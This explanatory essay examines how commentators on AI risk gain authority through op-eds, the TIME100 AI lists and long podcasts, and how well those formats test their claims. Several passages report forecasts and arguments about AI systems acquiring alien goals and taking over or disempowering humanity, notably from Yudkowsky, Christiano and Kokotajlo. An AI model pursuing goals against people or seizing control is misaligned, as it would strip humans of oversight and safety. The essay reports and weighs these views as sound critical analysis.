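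Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* attacked both March 2023 essays. She accused Harris and Yudkowsky of making a business out of panic and offering no evidence. The charge about motives would not show that either man was wrong, and she did not answer most of Yudkowsky's reasoning. Her expertise is in media and public relations, so her article has the same limitation as Harari's and is more useful on how alarm spreads than on whether it is justified.

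Scientific American, which had already published LeCun and Zador, ran an article by two present-harms critics, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, in its February 2024 issue. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they named wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real dangers, and urged policymakers to rely on research into them. The author notes listed Hanna's post at the Distributed AI Research Institute and Bender's professorship at the University of Washington. Both credentials fit the article's main subject well, but they are weaker evidence of expertise on what future systems will be able to do.

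Hanna and Bender became more visible after their article appeared. They published a book, *The AI Con*, in 2025, and the BBC was still quoting Bender as a critic of AI companies in May 2026 (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). But the broadcaster KQED traces the book to a satirical podcast the two had made together, so the article may have contributed little to their visibility.

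The bioethicist Nancy Jecker suggests in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that outlets looking for clicks are tempted to play up distant disasters. The *Scientific American* articles show that editors also publish the opposite view. Only a count of the articles editors accept and reject could show whether alarmed authors get published more easily.

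### Do op-eds change readers' minds?

The best evidence on persuasion comes from two experiments by Coppock and colleagues. For the first, they recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to read one of five real op-eds or none. The op-eds argued for libertarian positions on rail spending, climate change, a flat tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street. Everyone then answered the same questions about all five subjects, and the researchers contacted them again after 10 and 30 days. In the second experiment, 2,181 policy professionals, including journalists and congressional staff, took a similar test with four of the op-eds.

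According to the paper's *Errata*, the online readers moved toward the author's position by an average of 0.52 standard deviations, and the professionals by 0.28. On the main questions, which used seven-point scales, the online readers moved by between 0.4 and 0.9 points. About half of the effect was gone after ten days, but the rest remained after a month. Democrats, Republicans and independents tended to move in the same direction.

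These effects are large for a few minutes' reading, but the researchers gave the articles to people who might otherwise have skipped them. Coppock and colleagues estimate that even a very successful op-ed reaches about 0.2% of American adults. If a tenth of those readers changed their minds, national opinion would shift by 0.02 percentage points.

None of the op-eds was about AI, and the experiments measured persuasion, not the author's reputation. The researchers mention that name recognition in policy circles might be one reason to write op-eds, but they didn't ask readers whether they remembered the author or considered the author an expert. Each article also carried the same byline for every reader, so the results can't separate the effect of the name from that of the argument. To measure reputation, an experimenter could put different names on one article and ask readers weeks later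 whom they would trust on the subject.

An article may do more for its author's standing through a few well-placed readers than through the rest of its audience. Doocy, for example, read the TIME essay and quoted a line from it at a televised briefing.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a book whose title states its thesis, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that companies train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and so can't choose the goals the systems end up with. In their view, a system far more capable than people would pursue strange goals of its own, and humanity would not survive.

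The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. The *Times*'s technology columnist Kevin Roose profiled Yudkowsky days before publication, and its opinion columnist Ezra Klein interviewed him in October. Major newspapers and magazines reviewed the book. This publicity was clearly linked to the book, since the coverage was about it, though two years of earlier attention had given editors a reason to read it.

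Critics thought the authors' arguments did not merit this attention. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, wrote in *The Atlantic* that they had failed to make a scientific case for their claims, and that such warnings help AI companies by making their products seem powerful. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, takes the risk seriously but was also disappointed, because she found that the authors relied on a sudden leap in AI abilities without properly defending the idea.

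The book's defenders thought a serious argument was finally getting a hearing. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the organization behind the 2023 open letter, called it the most important book of the decade. Supporters can fairly say that a book gives critics much more to test than an op-ed does, and that Yudkowsky held these views long before they brought him any fame. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, also recommended the book, but his Nobel Prize is in economics, so his endorsement is better evidence that the book is clear than that its forecast is right.

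Both sides are partly right, because the title and the argument both drew attention. The reviews are more useful to a reader than the sales figures or the number of interviews. Collier, for example, objects to a particular step in the argument, and a reader can check in the book how well the authors support it.

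## How are people chosen for lists such as the TIME100 AI, and what does a place show?

A list of influential people contains only names and short profiles, without the argument that an opinion article gives readers to weigh, so readers have to trust whoever drew it up. The best-known list in this field is the TIME100 AI, TIME magazine's annual choice of the 100 most influential people in artificial intelligence, first published in September 2023.

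### How TIME picks the names

For the first edition, TIME's editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources. Jacobs wrote that they gathered hundreds of nominations, narrowed them to 100 people and interviewed nearly all of them. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led the work, said they wanted to highlight industry leaders, people outside the companies grappling with ethical questions, and innovators around the world using AI to address social problems.

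For the second edition, the editors interviewed their sources and also consulted members of the first list, according to TIME (2024). For the third, TIME (2025) described months of research, with recommendations from industry leaders and dozens of expert sources. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Regina Barzilay Named to TIME’s Third Annual List of the TIME100 AI* (2025) adds that the editors went through the year's key stories about AI.

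Ayesha Javed led the selection for both the 2025 and 2026 lists. The State of AI (2026), a commentary site, reports that she spent several months on the 2026 selection, relying partly on recommendations from industry figures and experts.

TIME's letters about the first three editions don't define influence, name the people who made recommendations, or give the number who backed each nominee. An outsider therefore can't repeat the selection or check a borderline case.

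Asking prominent people for names also favors people they already know. The State of AI argues that the result partly measures whom the field would like to see recognized. Earlier press coverage can also affect who is chosen, because editors who review the year's main stories will find the people reporters have already quoted. If that happens, the listing and the earlier coverage aren't independent endorsements.

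### Why most of the names are new each year

Ninety-one of the 100 people on the 2024 TIME100 AI list had not been on the first one. The 2025 list had 84 new people and 16 who had appeared before, according to TIME (2025). Those 16 were about one in twelve of the 191 people named on the first two lists. Each list names 100 people as the most influential in AI, and the three lists together include 275 different people.

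Jacobs took the 91 new names in 2024 as a sign of how quickly the field was changing. Some of the change was surely real, since new companies had grown up and several safety leaders had left OpenAI. But the influence of someone who runs a giant company doesn't come and go in a year. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive since 2015, was not among the Leaders, the category for heads of companies, in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023), but he was on the list a year later.

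Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was on each of the first three lists. In December 2025 TIME also made "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year, and DW names him among the eight people on one of the covers, along with Lisa Su, who runs the rival chipmaker AMD. Less than nine months later, neither was on the 2026 list. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026) points out that Nvidia had just reported some of the largest quarterly earnings in American corporate history. The company's only representative on the list was its head of sustainability.

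Вильтовский (2026), in the Russian news story *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ*, noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was also missing and attributed the absences to a shift away from suppliers of computing power. That explanation doesn't fit the rest of the list, which included the heads of Broadcom, Micron, Cerebras and CoreWeave, which all supply chips or computing power.

A simpler explanation is that the editors were looking for new people. According to the 2024 letter, they set out to find "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders", and the subheading of *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (Jacobs, 2026) has nearly the same phrase. This is sensible for a magazine, since readers would learn little from the same hundred names every September. But it means that the list partly measures novelty, so a commentator may drop off it without losing any influence,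 or may have been just as influential for years before first appearing.

### What "influential" covers

The 2026 list includes Liang Mong Song, co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and the celebrity Paris Hilton. The State of AI explains that Liang's decisions limit which chips China can make, whereas Hilton is on the list because a large audience hears what she says about AI. It objects that putting both under one heading hides this difference.

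Earlier lists were just as broad. In 2023 TIME chose the musician Grimes and a Japanese manga author who goes by Rootport. *The 10 most surprising inclusions in Time's AI 100 list* (Luo, 2024) picks out the Bollywood actor Anil Kapoor, the actress Scarlett Johansson, who has campaigned against deepfakes, and Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old who campaigns for victims of deepfakes. The 2024 list also included the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and the 2025 list included Pope Leo XIV.

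All of these people can affect what happens with AI, through money, factories, law, art, an audience or moral authority. They can do so without being good at judging the chance of a catastrophe. A chip executive, for example, may know a lot about how fast computing power will grow but very little about whether people can control the systems that use it. Even when the person is an AI researcher, readers can't tell from a place on the list which of the four questions behind "AI risk" that person can answer.

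Someone can be important enough to make the list and still be wrong, and TIME has never claimed otherwise. Jacobs called the first group "in many ways a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI. Person of the Year, the magazine's best-known title, also recognizes influence rather than merit. DW notes that earlier choices include Hitler and Stalin. PBS's *Architects of AI named Time magazine’s 2025 Person of the Year* (2025) reports that TIME deliberately chose the people who built AI over the technology itself, and that its announcement credited them with "wowing and worrying humanity".

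### Who on the lists warns about AI?

Each list comes with an editor's letter, and the people TIME names in it give a rough way to compare the editions. The table counts people named in the letter who were also on that year's list, have relevant credentials and have taken a position in the debate about AI risk. It leaves out company heads and politicians, whom TIME mostly mentions for their power.

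| Edition | Alarmed experts | Skeptical experts | Present-harms critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 (Geoffrey Hinton, Eliezer Yudkowsky) | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 (Andrew Yao) | 0 | 1 (Meredith Whittaker) |
| 2025 | 2 (Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell) | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 (partial) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these classifications are judgment calls. Yao, a Chinese computer scientist, counts as alarmed because he had called for an international body to regulate AI. Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, counts as a present-harms critic because she was worried that so much of AI depends on a handful of large companies. The 2026 row is based on press accounts of the letter, so the true counts may be higher than the zeros shown.

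The numbers are so small that the names are more informative than the totals. In 2023 the warnings came from a scientist who had left Google to speak out, and from Yudkowsky, whose TIME essay the letter mentions. The State of AI reports that in 2026 Jacobs wrote about a growing coalition of politicians and advocates, and named Senator Bernie Sanders, the union leader Liz Shuler and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, a co-founder of the Creators Coalition on AI. The site adds that critics on the list now have institutions behind them, whereas three years earlier the critics were researchers "worrying in public". Critics with institutions behind them can put more pressure on companies and governments than a lone researcher can, but they are less able to tell readers whether the danger is real.

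The zeros for skeptics cover only the letters, and the full lists do include skeptics. Princeton University's *TIME magazine’s TIME100 Artificial Intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who have argued that forecasts of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Yann LeCun was on the 2026 list, as was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start a company devoted to safe superintelligence. The letter doesn't mention Sutskever either, so it also leaves out people who take the danger seriously.

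A second count, limited to the Leaders category, shows where the most powerful alarmed people work. The category had 25 people in 2023, 24 in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025), and 26 in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026). All but two of the 75 places went to company executives, founders or investors. The exceptions were the head of a robotics research institute in 2023 and, in 2026, Arvind Raman, the acting head of the US government's center for AI standards.

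Only Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk were Leaders in all three of those years. All three consider the risk of catastrophe substantial. But they run companies that build the most advanced AI and would have been in the category whatever they thought about extinction, so their presence doesn't show whether the editors favor alarmed views.

The count also contradicts The State of AI, which describes the 2023 Leaders as mostly laboratory founders and academics. TIME listed none of the 25 with a university post, and the group included executives from Microsoft, Intel and Palantir and several investors as well as laboratory founders. Across the whole 2023 list, 43 people were corporate leaders or founders, according to the Daily Tribune, so the other categories had more room for researchers, artists, officials and campaigners.

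### Owners, sponsors and dinners

TIME's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, have money at stake in the industry the magazine covers. In 2023 Jacobs disclosed that they had invested in AI startups, and that Salesforce, the software company Marc Benioff runs, had also invested in AI companies. He said TIME disclosed these investments where they were relevant. People from Salesforce have been on at least three of the lists. Clara Shih, then head of its AI business, was a Leader in 2023, as was her successor, Adam Evans, in 2025. TIME also named the company's chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, in its announcement of the 2024 list.

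The magazine also does business with other companies on the list. The 2025 letter says that partnerships with firms such as OpenAI have helped make TIME one of the most cited sources on ChatGPT, and that the magazine has launched AI audio briefings with the data company Scale AI.

PepsiCo was the main partner for the 2025 list's dinner in San Francisco, and Cognizant, General Catalyst and Qualcomm were "signature partners". Ravi Kumar S, the chief executive of Cognizant, and Cristiano Amon, the chief executive of Qualcomm, were among that year's Leaders. In 2026 the main sponsor was Deloitte, Cognizant and Booking.com were signature partners, and Kumar was on the list again. Dodds (2026) reports in *Panelists Discuss AI’s Potential Impacts, for Better or Worse, on the Economy* that he also spoke at the dinner that September, on a panel with the chief executive of Booking and the head of a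 United Nations agency.

TIME also gives TIME100 AI Impact Awards. Ahead of an invitation-only gala at the Museum of the Future in Dubai, TIME (2025) announced four winners: Arvind Krishna of IBM, Grimes, the artist Refik Anadol and the Caltech professor Anima Anandkumar. Grimes had been on the 2023 list, Anadol was on the 2025 list later that year, and Krishna and Anandkumar were on the next one. TIME draws on the same circle for the awards and the lists, and calls it a community in its letters.

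There is no evidence that sponsors choose names or pay for places. The State of AI criticises the arrangement but reports no sign that they do. Kumar's two listings aren't evidence of it either, because a large company that sells AI services has a reason to sponsor a dinner about AI, and its chief executive may also be a plausible candidate for the list. The 2026 Leaders included Nigel Vaz, who runs the consultancy Publicis Sapient, which was not among that year's named sponsors.

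TIME's events business could influence its lists indirectly, even if no sponsor ever mentions a name. TIME has built a business on bringing the industry's leaders together, and in the site's words, "the list is what fills the room". Editors need honorees to come to dinners in San Francisco, London and Dubai, so they have a reason to choose people whom others want to meet. Fame and seniority make someone more appealing as a guest than sound judgment about AI risk does. Whether this pressure has changed any list is unknown, and guests may want to meet critics of the industry too.

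### What people do with a place

TIME published the 2026 list shortly after 8 a.m. New York time. About 40 minutes later, the news wires carried Cognizant's *Ravi Kumar S Recognized on TIME100 AI List* (2026). In the full headline, Cognizant credits Kumar with shaping the future of AI in business. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot and the picture agency Shutterstock put out announcements the same day. Companies often prepare such releases in advance and agree to hold them until the news is public.

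Universities and nonprofits do this too. Princeton claimed six people in its announcement, but only two were at the university at the time. The other four were former students, including Amodei, who earned his doctorate there, and the entrepreneur Richard Socher, who was a graduate student there for one academic year. Climate Change AI (2025) announced the listing of its co-founder Priya Donti, who works on using AI to cut emissions from power grids.

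Critics of the industry find a listing just as useful. Senator Chris Murphy's office republished his *TIME100 AI 2025* profile (Perrigo, 2025) on his official Senate website. The profile describes an essay in which Murphy accused leading AI companies of a "fraud" on the American people.

The meaning of a listing can change as others repeat it. TIME calls its choices influential, but Princeton wrote in a headline that the magazine was "honoring" them, and Cognizant wrote that it had "recognized" its chief executive. Both words suggest that somebody examined the person's work and approved of it. The phrase "one of the 100 most influential people in AI" is also short enough for a biography or for a host to read out before an interview, and the listeners then don't know why TIME chose the person. Donti's listing is fair evidence that people in her field value her work on power grids. If a producer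 invited her to discuss human extinction because of it, the listing would give the audience almost no evidence that she is an expert on that subject.

### Ranking people by citations

Other rankings don't rely on editors. AI 2000, from the Chinese research database AMiner, uses software to rank researchers by how often other researchers have cited their papers from leading conferences and journals over the previous ten years. It ranks each branch of AI separately, so someone who works on computer vision competes only with others in that branch.

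This method has clear advantages. Anyone with the same data can repeat the count, fame outside the field doesn't help directly, and people don't have to be willing to attend a dinner to be included. It would exclude Hilton, the Pope and nearly all the executives, while Hinton would do well by either method.

It would also exclude some people who know a good deal about AI risk. Yudkowsky has published mostly outside academic journals. Experts on regulation publish in other fields, and engineers at AI companies may publish very little.

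The two kinds of list also pick different people because citations and public attention are at most loosely connected, as the Reuters Institute's study of leading academics suggests. TIME's editors can correct for some of what citations miss. For example, few of the academics in the institute's sample were women, while the Daily Tribune counted 41 women and nonbinary people on TIME's first list.

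A ranking by citations is a better guide than TIME's list to who has contributed to the science of AI, but the list is better for finding out who has power over the technology, or at least who seemed to have it that year. Neither measures someone's competence on the risk of catastrophe. To judge that, a reader would need to look at the person's work on that question.

### What the lists do well

The strongest defense of the TIME100 AI is that it's journalism as well as a ranking. Seventeen reporters worked on the 2026 edition, and The State of AI, which criticizes the list, says the profiles are worth reading. LeCun's profile contains news. He told TIME that Zuckerberg called him on a Sunday in November 2025 and tried to talk him out of leaving Meta by suggesting he would struggle to raise money. LeCun announced his own company a month later, and by March it had raised $1.03 billion.

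The profile also says that LeCun is betting the money on his view that larger language models will never reach human-level intelligence, but that systems which learn a model of how the world works will. This claim is much more useful to a reader than his place on the list, because other specialists can dispute it and events may eventually test it.

The lists also include critics of the industry. The 2026 edition has A.G. Sulzberger, whose company, The New York Times, is suing OpenAI, and Sanders, who told the magazine that "we have to stop the development of superintelligence". The 2024 letter says the purpose was to put leaders such as Pichai and Whittaker, a former Google employee who criticizes the company, "in dialogue". A list meant only to please sponsors would probably have left such people out.

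A short profile can introduce readers to someone they would not otherwise have heard of, and to an argument they can follow up elsewhere. But it leaves little room to test what the person says, and listing critics alongside executives doesn't show who is right.

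## How do long podcasts choose their guests, and how well do they test them?

A profile on an influence list takes a few minutes to read, but a podcast interview can last four hours, so the host has time to ask what guests mean, how sure they are and what would prove them wrong. Whether that happens depends mainly on the host, who usually also chose the guest.

### What researchers have counted

The broadest count of podcast guests is the Pew Research Center's *Most Top-Ranked Podcasts Bring On Guests* (Stocking and Odabaş, 2024). It covers 434 of the most popular podcasts in the US and all 24,004 episodes they released in 2022. A language model found guests' names in the episode descriptions. Of these shows, 76% had a guest at least once that year, but only 27% had one in at least half of their episodes.

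The 22% of guests who appeared more than once made almost half of the 10,996 guest appearances. The 12% who went on several shows made 28% of all appearances. Other repeat guests were regulars on a single show, so repeat appearances don't always mean that many hosts chose the same person. For example, five people from The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, made nearly 150 appearances between them, about 90% on the outlet's own podcasts.

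Earlier research described in *The Cross-Partisan Voices of Podcasts and Their Social Media Ties* (DeMets and Saveski, 2026) found that conservative and liberal political podcasts had far fewer guests in common than chance would produce. DeMets and Saveski studied about 5,000 people who appeared on popular political podcasts over 13 months. Guests who regularly talked with the other side covered a narrower range of topics in those conversations than other guests did.

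DeMets and Saveski cite survey research in which 89% of podcast listeners believed that most of the content they heard was accurate. Nobody checked the episodes to see whether they were accurate.

The guest-mapping studies that DeMets and Saveski review cover popular podcasts in general or political ones, but none covers podcasts about AI. Pew's data also come from 2022, when ChatGPT was public for only the last month. The findings are therefore only suggestive about AI podcasts. Shows for people alarmed about AI and shows for people who think it is overhyped may share as few guests as liberal and conservative shows do, but checking this would require counting the guests they share.

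### How a guest gets invited

In a 2024 progress update for the Dwarkesh Podcast, one of the best-known podcasts on AI, host Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he turns down most people who ask to come on. He says he invites someone if he would learn a lot from two weeks of preparing for the interview, which often has nothing to do with how famous they are.

A host who has spent two weeks studying a guest's subject can tell more easily than most bookers whether the guest knows it. But this method also makes the choice of guests depend first on what interests the host. In the same update, Patel listed subjects he had neglected, including what was really happening in China and whether governments should take over AI development. Experts on those questions were less likely to be invited until he became interested.

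Patel also finds guests through other people's recommendations. He once asked on Twitter whom he should interview about the Second World War, and the writer Tanner Greer recommended the historian Sarah Paine, who became the show's most popular guest. For AI, Patel can often choose from people he already knows. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he introduced three guests as "some of the most insightful AI researchers I know" at the "openish" companies. An equally insightful researcher whom Patel had never met, or who worked for a more secretive company, would have been left out.

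The audience's response to earlier episodes also affects who comes back. Patel worried that a conversation with his friends Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, both AI researchers, might be too technical to be popular, but it did better than his two previous episodes, with famous chief executives. He concluded that listeners want the conversation he would have with his guests at dinner, without pauses to explain things. Such conversations give technical people a hearing they would seldom get on television, but they also make it harder for newcomers to follow the argument well enough to judge it.

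Finally, the guest has to be willing to talk for hours and be good at it. Patel wrote that an obscure scholar might be a great discovery or might "wilt under the camera", in which case he would have wasted a couple of weeks on an episode he couldn't air. He said he could take more of these chances if he made episodes faster. Until then, he has a good reason to prefer people who have already shown they can hold an audience. But Goldman warned that people can learn to speak fluently about a subject without knowing it.

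Someone who wants to spread a warning will accept podcast invitations that a researcher with a paper to finish turns down. In the spring of 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave long interviews to Patel and Lex Fridman within days of his TIME essay. In the forum thread *eliezer on the lunar society podcast*, which uses the earlier name of Patel's show, a supporter was pleased to see him on "a real media blitz tour".

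### Patel, Fridman and Zitron

Patel and Fridman interviewed Yudkowsky very differently. In *#368* (Fridman, 2023), which lasted almost three and a half hours, Fridman introduced him as a "researcher, writer, and philosopher on the topic of superintelligent AI". Patel said that in his four-hour interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he tried to think of reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and that Yudkowsky explained why each one was wrong. They spent more than an hour on the reasons Patel still thought catastrophe unlikely.

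One of those reasons was that AI models learn from human writing, so their minds might start out somewhat human. Yudkowsky replied that an actor who plays a character doesn't become that character. Patel asked whether learning from people at least made a good outcome more likely than training with no human influence. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the chance was close to zero either way.

Patel then pointed out that this was a much stronger claim than a warning against blind hope. Yudkowsky answered that a very intelligent system would end up with strange goals, and that most such goals are best achieved in a universe without people. Much of his argument depends on the premise that training gives AI systems goals that resemble a random choice from all possible goals. His near-zero figure makes sense if that is true, but not if training reliably pulls their goals towards human ones. Patel's questioning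 uncovered this premise, but neither he nor most of his listeners could tell whether it was true.

Fridman has stronger formal credentials. He has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering and works as a research scientist at MIT, according to *The Idiot* (2025), a profile in the Columbia Journalism Review. He also has a much bigger audience, with close to five million YouTube subscribers. In 2019, he was the lead author of a study favorable to Tesla's driver-assistance system. Elon Musk noticed it and invited him to Tesla for an interview, which raised his views from the thousands into the millions and gave him access to Silicon Valley.

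Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have all been on the show since. So have Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, whose estimates of the risk are about as far apart as possible. They appeared in separate episodes, so neither had to answer the other.

Fridman hardly ever challenges false statements, according to the profile, and says he is not a journalist. Siobhan McHugh, who studies podcasts, told CJR that his interviews are "glorified PR", which gets him important guests, who bring more listeners. Bhaskar Sunkara, the president of *The Nation* and a former guest, defended the approach, saying that people reveal a lot about how they see the world when they can talk at length on their own terms. That is a good reason to hear what an AI executive believes, but this kind of interview doesn't help a listener decide whether the belief is correct.

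*Better Offline*, which the writer Ed Zitron started in 2024, is hostile to the AI industry. He argues that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, costs far more than it earns and does much less than companies claim. Many episodes are monologues, and his guests are mostly technology journalists and other critics. He runs a public relations firm and is not an AI researcher, so he is better qualified to judge hype than what future systems could do.

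Zitron is much harder on AI companies than Patel or Fridman, but the executives he criticises usually aren't on the show to reply. A guest who shares his opinion of them has little need to defend it, just as an alarmed guest has an easier time with a host who is already worried. His show also concentrates on money and products. If AI systems are much less capable than companies say, as he argues, a catastrophe in the near future is less likely, but whether the companies lose money has little bearing on the danger.

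Of the three hosts, Fridman has interviewed people with the widest range of views on AI risk, while Patel asks the most searching technical questions. Not all of Patel's guests expect rapid progress. In an October 2025 episode, Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told him that AI agents able to work like an employee would probably take another decade. Willison (2025) recommended the episode in *Andrej Karpathy*. Still, TIME noted in its 2024 profile of Patel that some people criticise podcasts like his for being too friendly to technology leaders.

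### One exchange about the next year

On November 16, 2026, Patel released an interview with Paul Christiano, who leads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Christiano previously led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The opening minutes of *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) are a good example of what a long podcast can add to a quotation.

Christiano began with a general statement. He said AI had gone from a hypothetical risk at some point in the future to "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". A reporter could have printed that sentence, and readers would have had to guess what kind of risk he meant and how large it was. Patel asked whether he meant that AI might take over or disempower humanity in that time. Christiano said yes. Patel then asked how likely it was, and got three estimates:

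- The risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".
- It would be significantly above 10% if AI developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down.
- On the current path, with no slowdown, the chance of superintelligence within a year was perhaps one in three. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at almost everything.

Two short questions had turned a vague warning into an outcome, a period, several probabilities and a condition. Listeners can also check the numbers against each other. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence at about 33% and the chance of a takeover above 10%, both without a slowdown. If AI could take over only after reaching superintelligence, Christiano must expect people to lose control in more than three out of ten cases where it arrives. This fits Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s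 November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, which summarizes Christiano's chance of disaster as 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

The date makes the forecast more useful than most statements of p(doom). Suppose an observer trusts Christiano and a rival equally, and the rival gives superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving within the year. If it arrives, the observer should be 87% confident that Christiano has the better model. If it doesn't, the observer should be 59% confident that the rival does. The second shift is small because Christiano also thought superintelligence probably wouldn't arrive in that time. If companies do slow down, the year won't test his one-in-three estimate.

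Patel's headline for the interview, "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government", is accurate but gives no probability. People who see only the headline miss the details in the interview and learn less than they would from a careful news story.

Patel also disclosed in the introduction that Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, and the written notes add that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. According to the notes, he thinks companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. A pause could cost OpenAI a great deal, so his board seat isn't an obvious reason to suspect him of exaggerating.

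### What the format lacks

No independent fact-checker reviews guests' claims before they reach the audience. Patel's published transcripts partly make up for this by linking to evidence, though listeners have to check the claims themselves. For example, when Christiano said that security at the leading AI companies was too weak, the transcript linked to a research brief on the subject.

Hosts can also make mistakes. When Donald Trump told Fridman in 2024 that Kamala Harris was a communist and then a Marxist, Fridman replied that her father was the Marxist. According to CJR, *The New Yorker* had found that this was also false. Political claims like these are fairly easy to look up, but more hosts and nearly all listeners would probably miss a wrong statement about how an AI model learns.

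Interviews with one guest also usually lack an informed opponent. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long commentaries on AI news, said the Christiano episode was, more than usual, a chance for the guest to explain his perspective and "deliver an urgent message". He meant this as praise and called the episode an excellent speech. Mowshowitz went through the interview point by point, but he largely agreed with it, and listeners would have had to find his commentary themselves.

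The episode persuaded at least one specialist. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), published the next day, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that it gave him another reason to think enormous changes could be months away. He summarised Christiano's arguments, but also said that Christiano's reputation and former government post gave his words "considerable weight". That is a reasonable use of credentials, but it means Häggström's agreement is partly due to Christiano's standing.

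Patel's next interview episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), released on November 27, did have an informed opponent. He brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In the opening, Patel said that Kokotajlo believed AI was "likely to kill us all within the next few years". Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he did not think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years, but that people would probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals unless AI companies slowed down substantially.

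The two versions differ in both the outcome and the condition attached to it. Patel had prepared and had interviewed Kokotajlo before, but still got his guest's central claim wrong. The mistake lasted only a few minutes because Kokotajlo was there to correct it. If Patel had made it in an episode with someone else, many listeners would probably have remembered the wrong version as Kokotajlo's view.

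Because the conversation included two specialists, listeners could hear exactly where the two disagreed. They mainly disagreed about what happens when AI systems do AI research. Better systems might find ways to use the same chips and data more efficiently, which would produce still better systems, and so on. Erdil said there was perhaps a 10–20% chance that this loop would produce a huge leap within three years, and that there was too little evidence to be more confident. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. He thought AI was slightly more likely than not to take over the whole research process in 2027, and that progress would then probably speed up a lot.

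Both also made predictions for the following year. According to Patel's summary, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online store for video games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Listeners without technical training will be able to check the laundry prediction themselves.

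Patel had expected a debate, but wrote that the guests agreed much more than he thought they would. Both thought that even a 20% chance of such a leap meant society needed a serious plan. The episode therefore tested their views on how soon a transformation might come much more thoroughly than their view that society should prepare for one. A skeptic who thinks the whole argument is mistaken, or a critic who wants governments to deal with present harms first, would have raised objections that neither guest had reason to make.

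The guests come from a fairly small circle. Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil had all been on the show before. In September, Patel's notes to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) advertised an October panel in San Francisco held by one of his sponsors, the trading firm Jane Street, with Kokotajlo and Erdil among its four speakers. Nothing suggests that Jane Street chose Patel's guests, and anyone organising a debate on this question might think of the same two people. But their repeated appearances can make the debate look wider than it is.

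### How a host becomes an authority

Patel started his podcast as a student and had only a few hundred listeners when the entrepreneur Anil Varanasi gave him $10,000 to work on it full-time for six months. By his own account, he was "2 months away from quitting" for two years. In 2024, when he was 23, TIME recognised him as an interviewer on its list of the most influential people in AI. Its profile praised his thorough, technical interviews and said that people working on AI considered the show vital listening.

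In December 2024, Patel told Greenberg (2024), in *Human evolution and AI evolution (with Dwarkesh Patel)*, that he had learned less from four years of interviews than he could have, and that he was disappointed by how little he knew about many of his guests' fields. He said he understood a subject far better after writing about it, because writing showed him the gaps in his knowledge. He was also undecided about how AI would turn out.

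Six months later he published his own forecasts in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). Patel wrote, "I'm not an AI researcher," but he disagreed with Douglas and Bricken, who expected AI that could reliably operate a computer by the end of 2026. His main argument was that AI models don't learn on the job as people do. He gave even odds that AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn any office job as easily as a person by 2032.

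These forecasts are good in one respect, because they specify what would have to happen and by when. The disclaimer was useful too, but other people didn't always repeat it. Substack, which hosts Patel's newsletter, recommended the essay with the comment that "few people have more clarity on AI". Later that month Patel joked on Twitter that he had "pretended to know things about AI" on another podcast, according to Daniel Miessler's blog post *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*. Miessler admired Patel but thought the hundred or so hours Patel had spent building tools with AI models were too few to show what the models could do.

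Other shows invited Dwarkesh Patel as an expert in his own right. The Limitless Podcast reported his estimate of a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2040. In May 2026 TRIGGERnometry's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2026) said that his podcast had made him "a leading commentator on the subject of AI". As further evidence it mentioned his place on TIME's list, which he had earned by interviewing experts, though it dated the list to 2025 instead of 2024.

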